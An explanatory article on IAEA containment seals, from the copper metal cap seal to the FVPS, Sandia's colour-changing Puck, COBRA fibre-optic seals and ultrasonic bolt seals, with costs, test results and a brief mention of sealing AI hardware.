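# IAEA containment seals, from metal cap seals to electronic optical seals, and their use for AI hardware

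## What a safeguards seal does

A safeguards seal is a small device that closes a container, door or piece of equipment so that nobody can open it without leaving a trace. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states keep their nuclear material out of weapons, puts seals on drums of uranium, casks of spent reactor fuel and its own monitoring equipment. It calls the whole system of inspections, measurements and records behind those checks "safeguards". The agency verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's news report *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Some proposals for verifying international agreements on artificial intelligence would put similar devices on stored chips and server racks.

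### The time between visits

Nuclear safeguards are based primarily on accounting. Inspectors count fuel assemblies and containers, weigh some of them, measure the radiation from others, and compare the results with the records of the operator, the company or state body that runs the site. The results apply only to the day of the measurement, and inspectors may not return for months. In 2024 the IAEA carried out a little over 3,000 verifications at more than 1,300 sites, an average of two or three per site.

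For highly enriched uranium, the kind that can be used in a bomb, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one weapon, within one month (restated in a report on Iran, IAEA 2025). Measuring everything again every month would take far more inspectors than the agency has and would interfere with the operator's work. So it tries to reuse earlier measurements, which remain valid if inspectors can show that nobody has touched a container since they last measured its contents. The agency calls this unbroken assurance "continuity of knowledge" and relies mainly on seals and cameras to provide it.

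The current edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) lists several other uses for seals and cameras. They keep inspectors from counting an item twice during a stocktaking, protect the agency's instruments and working papers, and can "freeze" unmeasured material until someone has time to measure it.

Iran shows why seals matter when inspectors are away for a long time. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported for Reuters in June that Rafael Grossi, the head of the agency, wanted inspectors on any first visit to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing. The agency had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the American and Israeli attacks, and Iran had not told it how much survived or where it was. Inspectors could still give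 some weight to their earlier measurement of a container whose seal and walls were intact, but they would have to verify the rest again.

A seal gives evidence of entry but does not prevent it. A lock keeps people out, though someone who picks it and closes it again may leave no sign of having been there. An inspector removes the most common IAEA type, the metal cap seal, by cutting its wire, and anyone else on the site with a pair of cutters could do the same. *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (Hymel, 2014), a set of slides for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that develops seals, states that "Seals are not locks!" and requires a seal to give unambiguous evidence of entry that nobody can erase. The IAEA's handbook, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), also states that seals give no physical protection.

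The operator of an inspected facility owns the building, employs the guards, runs a workshop and has months without an inspector present, so it could defeat any lock an inspector installed. The operator can still open a sealed container at any time, but a good seal lets inspectors tell that it was opened.

### Three parts and two questions

In the IAEA glossary, a sealing system consists of the containment around the material, the means of applying the seal (a wire, a fibre or a bolt), and the seal itself. Inspectors have to examine all three.

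A steel drum can be sealed by running a wire through a lug on the lid and a lug on the rim, then joining its ends inside a small metal body, the seal. Someone who wants the contents can try to open the seal and close it again, cut the wire and rejoin it, or work the wire off the lugs if the inspector left too much slack. They can also cut a hole in the wall of the drum and weld it shut afterwards. Even a perfect seal is no help against this, which is why *Containment and Surveillance*, Richter's survey of IAEA techniques, rates the container as important as the seal. According to Richter, an on-site check must cover the container, the integrity of the seal and how the seal is attached to the item.

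An inspector checks a seal's identity, meaning whether it is the same seal that a colleague attached, and its integrity, meaning whether anyone has opened it since. The inspector needs both checks, because an operator could pass an integrity check by replacing the seal with an unbroken duplicate, or pass an identity check by opening the original and neatly closing it again. Some bolts that the IAEA uses to close fuel containers under water allow both checks. Each bolt contains a random arrangement of metal discs and a fragile element that breaks when somebody tries to remove the bolt. The reading device detects the break and can still identify the bolt from its discs.

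Identity is the harder of the two to secure. Every seal carries a number, but anyone who can read it can engrave it on a copy. So seal makers rely on random features left by manufacture and assembly. The metal cap seal has random scratches and smears of solder on the inside of its cap. COBRA is a seal whose loop is a bundle of plastic fibres, and closing its body cuts some of them in a pattern that differs every time. The fifth version also has reflective metal particles scattered through its plastic body. The containers that carry samples of nuclear material to the laboratory have a swirl in the plastic from moulding.

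Nobody chose these patterns, not even the manufacturer, so there is no drawing of them to steal. A forger has to reproduce a seal's pattern in every detail that the check examines. The inspector only has to compare the seal with a reference image, which the agency takes when it issues or attaches the seal and keeps on file. A coarse comparison makes the seal easier to forge, since a blurred photograph will match a rough copy. The agency also has to guard the archive, because someone who could swap the reference image would not need to copy the seal faithfully.

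### Passive and active, single-use and in situ

Passive seals, such as the metal cap seal and COBRA, need no power while in place. Active seals have a battery and electronics that keep testing whether the loop is closed and record every opening and closing. According to Hymel, the advantages of passive seals are that they are cheap to apply and check. But it may take forensic work to establish whether one is intact, and someone has to go up to the container to look, which in a nuclear plant means a dose of radiation. Active seals usually cost more, need a system to read them and may need maintenance. For a long time they were also much less common. Around 2006 the agency was using some 30,000 passive seals a year and about 2,000 active ones.

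In practice, passive and active seals differ in how soon an opening can be detected and whether it can be dated. Suppose somebody opens a container the day after an inspector leaves, and the next visit is six months later. With a passive seal, the inspector learns of the opening only at that visit and cannot tell when it happened. An active seal records the date and hour, and if the state has agreed to a data link, the IAEA in Vienna can learn of the opening long before the next visit. Only the data link helps much if the goal is to detect an opening within a month.

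Seals also differ in whether they can be reused and whether they can be checked in place. A single-use seal cannot be used again once someone has opened it, so the inspector fits a new one. An inspector can check an in situ verifiable seal without removing it. A seal can be both, although the IAEA's 2011 handbook lists the two as separate categories. For example, an inspector can photograph a COBRA seal on the container at repeated visits, but the seal cannot be reused once removed. The traditional metal cap seal is single-use and goes to Vienna for examination, so each check uses up a seal and the result comes after the inspector has left the site. Electronic seals are reusable and can be checked in place.

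Some of these designs use optical fibre, a thin strand of glass or plastic that guides light along its length. Light sent in at one end comes out at the other unless something has cut the strand or bent it sharply. Fibre makes a better loop than copper because, as Richter notes, it is generally harder to tap, bypass or repair. Anyone can bypass a copper loop by clipping a second wire around the point where they mean to cut it.

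Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Authentication, in its simplest form, uses a secret key shared by the seal and the agency. The seal computes a short code from its message and the key, and sends the code with the message. The agency repeats the calculation, and if the codes match, the message came from a device with that key and nobody altered it on the way. A message can have either protection without the other. Richter describes a radio seal at an American plutonium store that authenticates its transmissions without encrypting them, so an eavesdropper could read them but not forge one. Inspectors care most about preventing forgery, though the state may care more about who else can read the messages.

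### The legal basis

Safeguards agreements limit where the IAEA may apply seals. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards through these agreements, which follow a standard text. According to Richter, the version for members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, lets the agency apply seals and other tamper-indicating devices to containments only if the parties have agreed to this and specified it in the subsidiary arrangements.

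Those arrangements are a second, more detailed document. The model text, IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), has a general part for the whole country and a separate attachment for each facility. The two sides can amend the arrangements by exchanging notes. Much of the negotiation over equipment therefore happens facility by facility, after the state has signed the main agreement. The operator also knows about the seals from the start, so their security cannot depend on keeping their locations secret.

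The same agreements make accounting the measure of fundamental importance and treat seals and cameras as a complement to it. A broken seal is therefore treated as an anomaly, which does not necessarily mean that anyone removed anything. A forklift may have caught the wire, or staff may have had to get in during an emergency. The state is expected to notify the agency by the fastest means available, and the model text sets a limit of 72 hours for changes to a containment that the facility's attachment lists. Inspectors then measure the material again to find out whether any is missing. Some false alarms are thus tolerable, provided that someone can still reach what is behind the seal.

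### From issue to removal

Before the IAEA authorises any equipment for inspections, it has specialists assess the equipment's vulnerabilities. Under the 2011 handbook, an independent body must do this for sealing systems. For metal cap seals, the agency then photographs the inside of each cap before the seal goes into the field. A fibre seal's pattern does not exist until the seal is closed, so the inspector records it immediately afterwards.

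The inspector verifies the container's contents, threads the loop, closes the seal and records which seal is on which container. The seal may stay there for a few months or several years. On later visits, an inspector checks it in place or cuts it off and fits a new one. Removed seals that need laboratory examination go back to headquarters, where the agency can test them for radiation before comparing them with their reference images.

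An inspector does not have to be present both when a seal is attached and when it is removed. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal* (2017), a Sandia paper, describes a practice in which operators may apply seals or remove them, but not both. The 2011 handbook has a milder form of this rule for one electronic seal, which the operator's staff may attach as long as inspectors verify it before anyone detaches it. Without these rules, an operator could attach and remove a seal that no inspector had ever seen on the container, and only the operator could vouch for the period covered by its record.

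The rule becomes expensive when containers move often. Sweden's planned underground repository for spent fuel would need seals applied and removed about once a day for several decades. According to the Sandia paper, present practice would require inspectors to be permanently present at one or both ends of the route. The paper calls for a seal that an operator could apply, verify and remove with the agency's approval. It also acknowledges that the case is delicate because nobody can go back and verify a canister once it is underground.

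Inspectors normally respond to a doubtful seal by measuring the material again, but they can't do this with canisters of this sort. Spent fuel stored above ground in thick-walled casks is a similar case, since the operator means to store the casks for a very long time and does not plan to open them for a yearly stocktaking. Richter remarks that the legal texts gave seals and cameras a supporting role when inspectors could still reach most material, and that seals and cameras have become more important since.

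For material that is difficult to verify, the agency therefore normally applies two measures together, which may be two seals of different types or a seal and a camera. According to the glossary, the purpose is to increase confidence in the result and reduce the need to verify the material again. If each measure would miss a given intrusion one time in twenty, both will miss it one time in four hundred, but only if they fail independently. Two identical seals are vulnerable to the same trick, so an operator who has learned to defeat one can defeat both. Even two different seals on one lid share a container, and a hole in its wall bypasses both.

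## The metal cap seal and its replacement

The metal cap seal is a copper and brass capsule, no larger than a coin, that holds the ends of a wire loop. Inspectors have used it since the 1960s. In 2022 the agency began replacing it with a seal that inspectors can check without removing it from the container.

### From Vienna to the container and back

New caps look much alike, so the agency's staff add scratches and solder to each one by hand before they photograph and issue it. Heidi Smartt, who leads a project on new seals at Sandia, described this "scratch and solder" step to the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International*. Each seal also has a number. The base has unique markings on its inside surface too, according to Wagman's *Small device, big effect*, a 2022 article in the agency's magazine.

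An operator can study the outside of a metal cap seal for as long as it is on the container, but has to open the seal to see the marks inside, which makes those marks harder to copy. The inspector cannot see them from the outside either, and so has to take the seal apart to check its identity.

At the facility, the inspector records the number, passes a multistranded wire around whatever needs closing, brings the ends into the base and snaps a double copper cap over them. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a rival design meant to work with the same sort of wire. The cable used there was braided steel, 1.24 mm across including its plastic coating, with seven strands of nineteen filaments each. Someone who cuts such a cable and wants to hide the cut must rejoin 133 filaments, or at least make a join that passes for whole wire.

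At the next visit, an inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the old cap, base and wire to Vienna. Staff there open the seal and compare the scratches and solder with the photograph. They also look for signs that somebody else opened it first, though the photograph is less useful for this. Smartt said that examiners have to feel the seal and look for anything about its appearance that worries them, a judgement she called "relatively subjective".

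That judgement matters a lot because if an operator opens the original seal and closes it neatly, the seal will still match its photograph. Only an examiner who noticed a slightly bent rim or a mended wire would catch the intrusion.

The delay before a seal is examined also causes problems. If a seal fails its examination three weeks after the inspection, the inspector has already gone home, and the new seal on the container is evidence only for those three weeks. Someone has to go back and measure the contents again, and if material did leave the container, the operator has had three more weeks to move it.

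### Why it lasted

The metal cap seal's main attraction is its price. Smartt put the material at perhaps a dollar. Her colleague Cody Corbin, a materials chemist, told Nuclear Engineering International that a COBRA seal costs about a hundred dollars and that electronic seals can cost a few thousand. At 17,000 seals a year, roughly the current rate, the material for metal caps would cost about $17,000, and the same number of COBRA seals would cost $1.7 million. That is a hundred times as much, but the agency could afford it, since it is only about 1% of the €162 million regular safeguards budget that the IAEA reported for 2023. The agency would also need fewer COBRA seals than caps, because a COBRA seal can stay in place through several checks.

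Because it is passive, it can also stay attached in a store for years without maintenance. It is quick to attach and detach, which the IAEA's 2011 handbook treats as a safety benefit because inspectors spend less time near radioactive material.

In *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (2021), Enders, Baird and colleagues, who were members of the IAEA team working on the replacement, described the metal cap seal as ingrained in the culture of safeguards and expected replacing it to be a significant challenge. The new seal had to balance cost, security and usability, and be acceptable for joint use, in which the IAEA shares equipment with other inspectorates.

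Single use helps security by limiting the time an operator has to work on any one seal to the gap between two checks. White and colleagues call periodic replacement a best practice for this reason. They apply the same argument to whole designs, where it counts against the metal cap seal, because anyone who found a weakness in that design decades ago could have exploited it ever since.

### Counting seals and minutes

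The IAEA often publishes the number of seals it verifies, but the figures do not all count the same thing. For 2009, the handbook separates seals that inspectors detached from seals checked in place, and gives a typical yearly number of metal cap seals. *Safeguarding the Future*, the IAEA's 2020 call for a new seal, gives a lower number for the same type. Wagman and an IAEA news report on the new seal each give a figure for 2021. *Nuclear Verification*, a chapter of the IAEA's annual report for 2022, gives a round figure for a normal year, and an IAEA summary sheet covers 2023. Xinhua reported the number for 2025.

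| Year | Seals | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 19,662 | Seals detached and verified |
| 2009 | 8,532 | Seals verified in place |
| Typical year, as of 2011 | 20,000 | Metal cap seals verified |
| Typical year, as of 2020 | Over 15,000 | Metal cap seals distributed and verified |
| 2021 | Over 17,000 | Passive seals verified |
| 2021 | 27,900 | Seals verified, type not stated |
| Typical year, as of 2022 | Nearly 30,000 | Seals verified, type not stated |
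| 2023 | 26,000 | Seals verified, type not stated |
| 2025 | Over 24,000 | Seals verified, type not stated |

The two figures for 2021 differ by more than 10,000, and neither Wagman nor the news report explains why. Both describe the seals almost identically, as attached to nuclear material, critical equipment or the agency's own instruments. The larger figure most likely also counts electronic seals and other types that inspectors check in place. The 2009 figures support this, since detached and in-place seals together came to 28,194, close to the larger 2021 figure. But COBRA is a passive seal that inspectors check in place, so it is unclear whether the smaller figure includes it.

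Smartt said that examining the returned seals takes the IAEA "about two staff". As a rough estimate, if all 17,000 passive seals of 2021 were metal caps that went back to Vienna, and two people each spent 220 eight-hour days on nothing else, each would have examined about 39 seals a day, at a little over 12 minutes per seal. The time falls to under 11 minutes with the 20,000 seals of the 2011 handbook and rises to 14 with the 15,000 of 2020.

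In those 12 minutes the examiner has to log the seal, open it, find its photograph, compare the cap and the base, inspect the wire and record the result. This is feasible, but nearly all of these seals are presumably sound, and it is hard to stay alert for a rare and subtle fault by the thirtieth seal of the day. On the same assumptions, if each examiner costs the agency $120,000 a year (an assumed figure), the labour to check a seal costs about $14, many times the price of the seal's material.

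The estimate leaves out the inspectors' work. They have to carry the seals back, hand them over and fit a new one at each check. Until the new seal came, they also recorded by hand who had attached each seal, where and when.

### Machines to help the examiners

The 2011 handbook calls the visual inspection of each seal "very labour intensive" and describes a programme to modernise it, with one part for the cap and one for the wire.

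The agency turned to laser surface authentication for the cap. A laser beam sweeps across the metal, and sensors record how its microscopically rough surface scatters the light. The record works as a fingerprint that a computer can compare with an earlier one. The roughness is natural to the metal, and a forger would have to reproduce detail much finer than a scratch or a smear of solder. The agency expected more automation and fewer errors than with photographs. It also hoped to check seals at the facility, or even on the container, once every seal in the field had a fingerprint on file.

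The agency planned to inspect the wire with an eddy current probe, with field use expected in 2012. A coil in the probe carries an alternating current, which makes small currents circulate in nearby metal. A break or join in the metal disturbs these currents, so such a probe can find a mended cut hidden under a plastic coating.

Each of these measures would have strengthened a different part of the examination. A laser fingerprint makes it harder to swap a seal for a copy, but does not help against an operator who reopens the original. An eddy current probe finds a repaired wire but cannot test whether somebody has prised the cap off its base and pressed it back on. To check that, the examiners would still have relied on sight and touch.

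The laser fingerprints did not lead to routine checks in the field. In 2020, nine years after the handbook, the agency was still asking inventors for a way to authenticate a seal on site without breaking it and sending it to Vienna. White and colleagues wrote in 2024 that checking a returned metal cap seal still took significant time, effort and money.

### The field verifiable passive seal

The 2020 call gave companies and individuals until 27 July to submit proposals on paper. According to White and colleagues, the agency published about 40 requirements for the new seal. Inspectors had to be able to verify it in place and fit it with as few tools as possible. Each seal needed a unique identity and a body that would show tampering, and it had to survive a 1.2 m drop and being stepped on.

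The agency's own staff designed the seal that it adopted. According to the annual report for 2022, they took 12 months to go from concept to authorised seal, assessing thousands of variations and testing prototypes to destruction. A member state, unnamed in the report, gave considerable financial and technical support. The IAEA showed the new seal, called the field verifiable passive seal (FVPS), to delegates at its General Conference in 2022.

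Like the metal cap seal, the FVPS is a coin-sized body that closes a loop. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, a tough plastic, instead of copper and brass. An inspector can attach it without tools, and it needs no battery or maintenance. Unique structures and patterns etched into its parts identify each seal, as the scratches and solder did in the metal cap seal.

The larger change is the handheld reader that inspectors now carry. Wagman describes it as a device with its own software and a special lens and light in a purpose-built case. When inspectors attach a seal, they enter its location and take three reference photographs, which the reader sends to headquarters with the facility details. At a later visit, an inspector photographs the seal again with the same type of device and compares the new pictures with the reference set. The reader also automatically records who attached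 or checked the seal, where and when, so inspectors don't have to do that paperwork.

An inspector who finds a suspect seal with the FVPS can ask the operator for an explanation, call for a measurement and look for other damage on site, before anything is moved. Nicolette Seyffert, a member of the team that introduced the seal, said that tampering is "immediately obvious" with the reader. But neither Wagman nor the annual report gives an error rate or the results of the destructive tests, so outsiders cannot tell how often the reader misses a careful attack or rejects a sound seal.

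The IAEA's claims about copying also vary in strength. Wagman writes that the etched patterns ensure that nobody can replicate or replace the seal, while the annual report claims only that nobody can replicate them without detection. The second claim is easier to believe because it depends on how closely the seal is examined. Neither publication explains how the FVPS patterns are produced. If a machine etches them from a file, someone could steal the file, which isn't a risk with random smears of solder.

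Checking seals in the field moves some of the work from Vienna to the container, where the inspector is exposed to radiation while photographing the seal. It requires a camera, and Corbin pointed out that some facilities may not allow one. The inspector also has to trust the reader, because someone who tampered with its software could make a bad seal pass. With the metal cap seal, the photograph and the examiner were both in Vienna, out of the operator's reach.

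Because an FVPS need not be removed at every visit, the agency uses fewer seals, but an operator may have years to study the same one. The agency can keep the protection of regular replacement by still replacing some seals at each visit, though it then loses part of the saving. Neither Wagman's article nor the annual report gives a price for the FVPS. On the rough estimate above, a metal cap seal costs about $15 per check, including labour, so a more expensive FVPS would pay for itself only by staying on through several checks or by saving inspectors' time.

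The changeover has been slow. The IAEA began it in 2022 with a pilot batch and planned wider use from 2023. In July 2024 it wrote that the FVPS "is starting to replace" the metal cap seal. In August 2025, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reported that the FVPS "continues to gradually replace" it. The 2025 report lists the successor to the electronic seal as in use at eight facilities in four states, but it gives no numbers for the FVPS and no date for the last metal cap seal.

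The examination of metal cap seals will continue for some time after the last one is issued, because seals on material that inspectors visit every few years will be the last to come back.

### Sandia's colour-changing seal

With the FVPS, an inspector still has to compare photographs. Smartt, Corbin and their colleagues at Sandia wanted a seal whose damage anyone could see at a glance. They built a prototype called the Puck, using the IAEA's published requirements as a design guide, although the agency was not their customer.

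The seal is a transparent 3D-printed disc, 30 mm across and 15 mm high, filled with a mixture that turns black in air. The active ingredient is L-DOPA, a colourless chemical that reacts with oxygen in an alkaline solution to form a dark substance similar to melanin, the pigment of hair and skin. The team soaked multicoloured water beads, made of the absorbent material found in nappies, in this solution and chopped them in an ordinary blender. They then set the pieces in silicone, which holds them apart and lets oxygen spread between them. The pieces settle differently each time, so every seal has its own pattern of coloured specks, which an inspector can photograph for reference.

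If someone drills into the disc, air gets in and the contents darken from the hole outwards. The reaction does not reverse, even if the intruder removes the oxygen. According to Corbin, the change is visible within an hour or so and unmistakable within a day. He suggested that a surveillance camera in the room could pick it up, and the agency could then send an inspector early. A metal cap seal, however, looks the same from across a room whether or not somebody has opened it.

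The wire was the difficult part of the design, because it has to pass through the disc without letting in any air, yet air has to rush in when somebody pulls the wire out. The designers put a rubbery plug at each of the four points where the wire enters or leaves. Inside each plug, small teeth let the wire slide forward but not back, like those of a cable tie. A hollow cone next to the teeth collapses under a strong pull and lets air in. The inspector needs no separate tool to fasten the wire. The disc is a single block with no cap to prise off, so it doesn't have the joint that depends most on an examiner's judgement in the metal cap seal.

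White and colleagues assembled 83 of these seals for testing. One falsely turned black when it left the oxygen-free box where the team had built it, and four more did when the testers inserted the wire, so 6% of the seals had failed before any reached a container. Pulling the wire back out turned the seals black, as intended.

The seals survived drops from 3 m, more than twice the height the IAEA specified, and a load of 350 pounds (about 160 kg). The agency had asked for a seal that could last up to three years at temperatures between −50 and +150 °C, but the team tested only from −30 to +70 °C, for at most four days. The seals looked unchanged at 40 °C and below but darkened noticeably at 55 and 70 °C. Up to 500 hours of ultraviolet light had a similar effect. The reaction still worked in seals darkened by heat, which turned fully black within one or two hours of drilling.

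The team tested the effect of radiation by leaving eight seals for 12 days in a chamber with a plutonium-beryllium neutron source. Seals that touched the source turned almost completely black and showed no further change when drilled, so this damage would also hide a new hole. Seals 15 to 20 cm away, at a dose rate of about 1 millisievert an hour, looked like an unexposed seal and still reacted within 30 minutes of drilling.

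The most serious problem was that the seals darkened in storage. After three or four months at room temperature, some were dark enough for an inspector to mistake them for tampered ones. To find the cause, the team built 85 more seals in 17 variants that differed in number of plugs, mixture and coating. Only the seals without plugs still looked fresh after four months. White and colleagues suspect that the plug material dries out and becomes porous, which lets air in. A wire cannot be threaded through a seal without plugs, so the variants that lasted could not serve as loop seals.

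*Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, 2024), the slides for the same conference talk, lists 14 variants instead of 17, for a total of 70 seals. It records five false alarms after three days and about 20 after 128 days, more than a quarter of the batch. If the agency had the same rate among 17,000 seals, inspectors would face nearly 5,000 false alarms and have to measure each container again. They would soon learn to ignore dark seals, and an operator who had opened one could hope that it would pass as old. White suggests that ageing might help to identify a seal because it would be hard to counterfeit, but a seal that keeps darkening looks less like its reference photograph every month.

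The tests covered accidents, ageing and simple tampering by drilling or by pulling the wire. They did not include a vulnerability assessment, in which specialists try to open the seal undetected. An obvious attack would be to work in an atmosphere without oxygen, as the manufacturer must, so that the mixture would not change colour until air reached it. The intruder would still have to repair the physical damage to the collapsing cone and the plastic shell.

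White and colleagues planned to try other rubbers for the plugs. With Oak Ridge National Laboratory, they were also developing a version with a small acoustic chip inside the disc that would monitor the wire and could be read from a distance by an inspector. By March 2026 the colour-changing seal had still not reached the market. Sandia National Laboratories was looking for partners to develop the material and was still testing it against extreme temperatures and ultraviolet light, according to its notice to potential licensees, *Tamper Indicating Material for High-Value Assets*. It proposed using the material for medicines, drug tests, art and jewellery, and cargo containers. Smartt had told Nuclear Engineering International that the IAEA's use of about 18,000 seals a year was a small market for a manufacturer.

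## Fibre-optic and ultrasonic seals checked on site

Inspectors could check some seals in place long before the FVPS. Since about 1990, they have checked COBRA, a fibre-optic loop seal, by photographing it on the container. In spent fuel ponds, where nobody can thread a loop by hand, they use metal bolt seals, which they read with an ultrasonic probe.

### How a COBRA seal works

According to Richter, the first fibre-optic seal, the Fiber Lock, came from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the decade after 1967, and Sandia developed COBRA in the decade after that. Harvey's *An In Situ Verifiable Security Seal System for International Safeguards* describes the original body as two hinged pieces that drove a serrated blade through part of the cable when closed.

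Later seal bodies are a single piece of clear polycarbonate. *TID Environmental Performance Testing* (Tanner, Undem and colleagues, 2002) describes how to assemble one. The paper reports tests of seals for the Mayak store in Russia, which was meant to hold material from nuclear weapons. The cable contains 64 plastic fibres in a black jacket. The inspector cuts a length with scissors, loops it through whatever needs closing and pushes both ends into the body. A hand tool then presses down pins, which clamp the cable, and a blade, which cuts some of the fibres depending on how they happen to lie. The tool also trims the ends of the cable flush with the face of the seal.

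To read the seal, the inspector puts its face into a reader that shines light into the ends of the cable. Only intact fibres carry the light round the loop, so severed ones stay dark. A camera photographs the magnified pattern of bright dots, and the inspector compares it with the reference image.

The photograph can also reveal whether the loop has been cut. Anyone who cut the cable to open the container would have to match and rejoin the two cut ends of each fibre, or some of the bright dots would go dark.

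If the blade cut or missed each of the 64 fibres independently, there would be 2^64 possible patterns, about 18 billion billion. The real number is much smaller because a blade tends to cut neighbouring fibres together. Even so, a forger making seals at random would take a long time to match a pattern by chance. But the pattern is visible from outside the seal, unlike the scratches in a metal cap seal, so an operator with a lamp and a magnifier can study it for as long as the seal stays on.

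### Reflective particles and digital readers

The fibre pattern identifies the cable ends but not the plastic around them. COBRA V, the fifth version, has reflective particles in the plastic to identify it as well. According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook, the particles settle at random during moulding and appear in the same photograph as the fibres, so one picture records both the loop and the body.

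Sandia also used the particles in a separate seal-like label, the reflective particle tag, which holds flakes of hematite, a shiny iron oxide, in clear acrylic. Each flake works like a tiny mirror and looks bright only when light strikes it at the right angle. Changing the lighting would therefore expose a printed picture of the tag. Drilling into the plastic or melting it moves the flakes permanently.

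The same property makes the tag awkward to read, because the lamp and camera must be in the same positions as when the reference image was taken. Sandia's safeguards department (2013) listed difficulty aligning the reader as the tag's disadvantage. The COBRA V reader grips the seal body, which should make alignment easier.

The readers for the Cobra seal have changed more than the seal. Harvey's camera photographed the seal automatically when it went into the slot. *Modified Cobra Seal System* (Drayer and Ystesund, 1989) describes a replacement for that camera, a still video camera that stored images on magnetic disks and allowed the use of more commercial parts. *Cobra Sealing System* (Vodrazka and Cermak, 1991) reports that, after field trials, the IAEA put almost sixty seals on two Canadian facilities. Inspectors there could check the seals in extreme weather without replacing them, which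 saved substantial time.

By 2000 Tanner and colleagues were using an ordinary digital camera with special optics. Its memory held 63 images, so they had to stop partway through a batch of 70 to download them. Comparing the images was still a "tedious manual process", although a Japanese institute had built a semi-automatic reader for COBRA in the late 1970s or early 1980s. According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook, inspectors print the new image and compare it with the old one. Hymel's 2014 slides show a newer reader, the iCOBRA.

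### What the tests found

Tanner and colleagues tested 70 seals of each type because, if none failed, they could conclude with 90% confidence that the failure rate was below 3.2%. If the true rate were 3.2%, the chance of no failures among 70 seals would be 0.968^70, or about 10%.

None of the COBRA seals failed at temperatures between −20 and 50 °C or at 90% humidity. Three failed when the testers hung a 50-pound (23 kg) weight from each loop for a minute. The cable had slipped slightly back into the body, which the testers noticed only when they saw blurred images. The assembly tool had broken about halfway through the batch, so the team finished the rest by hammering the blade down with a screwdriver. All three failures were among the seals assembled this way. Three out of roughly 35 is a failure rate of about 9%, so inspectors should probably not improvise a replacement if their tool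 breaks in the field.

The next test jerked each loop with a 5-pound weight dropped 30 cm. It caused no new COBRA failures but pulled apart nine metal cap seals, all with the same kind of crimped sleeve holding the wire.

Radiation is the main weakness that Sandia's slides list for COBRA. Tanner and colleagues exposed six more seals to gamma rays in steps, up to 2 million rads. At 500,000 rads the images were too dark to compare with their reference images, and the clear bodies had turned gold. That dose was more than 200 times what the team expected a seal at Mayak to receive in 50 years.

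A seal would take about 570 years to accumulate 500,000 rads in a store where the dose rate is 0.1 rads an hour, but only about three weeks at 1,000 rads an hour, which is possible close to unshielded spent fuel.

A seal can also be too large for its intended location. At Mayak, the fibre cable was too thick for the holes in the storage shaft covers, and the seal's body would have stuck out above the surface. Tanner and colleagues recommended COBRA for boxes of monitoring equipment and metal cap seals for the containers of nuclear material.

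### Use and price

According to Sandia slides from 2013 and 2014, the IAEA used about 1,200 COBRA seals and 18,000 metal cap seals a year. When they ran their tests in 2000, Tanner and colleagues listed a price of $32 for each COBRA seal and $10,000 for the camera system and printer. A metal cap seal cost $1 at the time. Corbin later gave a figure of about $100 per COBRA seal, so 1,200 seals a year would cost about $120,000.

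On the earlier rough estimate, checking a metal cap seal costs about $15 in material and laboratory labour. A $100 COBRA seal would have to last through seven checks, or a little under two years of quarterly visits, to match that cost per check. This excludes the reader and the inspector's time. COBRA takes longer to attach than a metal cap seal but does not need replacing at each visit. For a container that the operator opens every few months, the metal cap seal is cheaper.

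### Bolts that inspectors read with sound

Spent fuel is stored in ponds under several metres of water, which cools it and shields staff from radiation. A seal there has to withstand intense radiation for years, and inspectors have to read it from the edge of the pond with a long tool. The solution was to replace one bolt on a container or rack with a bolt that is itself a seal.

The main ultrasonic seal designs come from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, at Ispra in Italy. Its JCSS (JRC CANDU sealing system) holds down stacks of fuel from CANDU reactors, a Canadian type. Its ultrasonic sealing bolt (USSB) closes the lids of containers for fuel from light-water reactors, the most common type. Ispra and Sandia tested early versions side by side at the Kahl reactor in Germany, and both worked. Canada and Sandia developed another version with a random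 coil for CANDU storage racks.

The reading head fits over the bolt and sends pulses of ultrasound, sound too high for people to hear, into the metal. Each disc inside the bolt reflects part of each pulse. Sound travels through steel at a little under 6 km a second, so the echo from a disc one centimetre deeper arrives about 3.4 microseconds later. A motor turns the probe to scan the bolt, and the computer compares the echoes with those recorded at installation.

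The echoes also change when the bolt's metal link has broken. The discs still identify a broken bolt, so the inspector can tell that nobody has swapped the original for a broken substitute.

These bolts last for decades because they have no battery, electronics or plastic to wear out. Each bolt is identified by the arrangement of metal inside its metal body, and radiation, heat, pressure and corrosion have little effect on that arrangement.

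*Developments in the deployment of Ultrasonic Bolt Seals* (Lahogue, Synetos and colleagues, 2014) describes how seals made by Ispra more than 20 years earlier performed in the ponds of the La Hague reprocessing plant in France. The reading system failed at the beginning of 2012, but the seals still worked. Ispra adapted its JCSS reading head to fit the old bolts, and by the end of 2013 inspectors had read and identified every one. They read the oldest seals as intact, removed them, read them again as broken but identifiable, and fitted new ones.

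The episode also shows that the reader and archive must last as long as the seal. If the agency had lost the old recordings, it could have confirmed that the links were intact, but not that the bolts were the original ones.

At La Hague the bolt records any opening. It also blocks a locking mechanism clamped over the handles a crane uses to lift the rack, so nobody can move the rack in the normal way without first removing the seal. This is especially useful for fresh MOX fuel, which contains plutonium and which inspectors have to verify more often. Used fuel gives off a blue glow in water that they can check with a special viewer, but fresh fuel does not, so without seals they would have to measure its radiation item by item. Lahogue and colleagues estimated that reading the seals could cut verification time for fresh MOX fuel by a factor of ten.

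By 2014 IAEA and Euratom inspectors had installed more than 700 JCSS seals around the world. *Ultrasonic sealing system developed for Atucha 1 & 2* (Bonino and Littmann, 2017) describes another system for the fuel ponds of two Argentine reactors.

Installing the bolts takes some skill. Inspectors spend a day and a half of the Joint Research Centre's two-day course, *JRC ultrasonic seals for underwater and dry storage*, practising with real tools and a full-scale copy of a pond. The course also teaches them to guide an operator who has to carry out part of the work.

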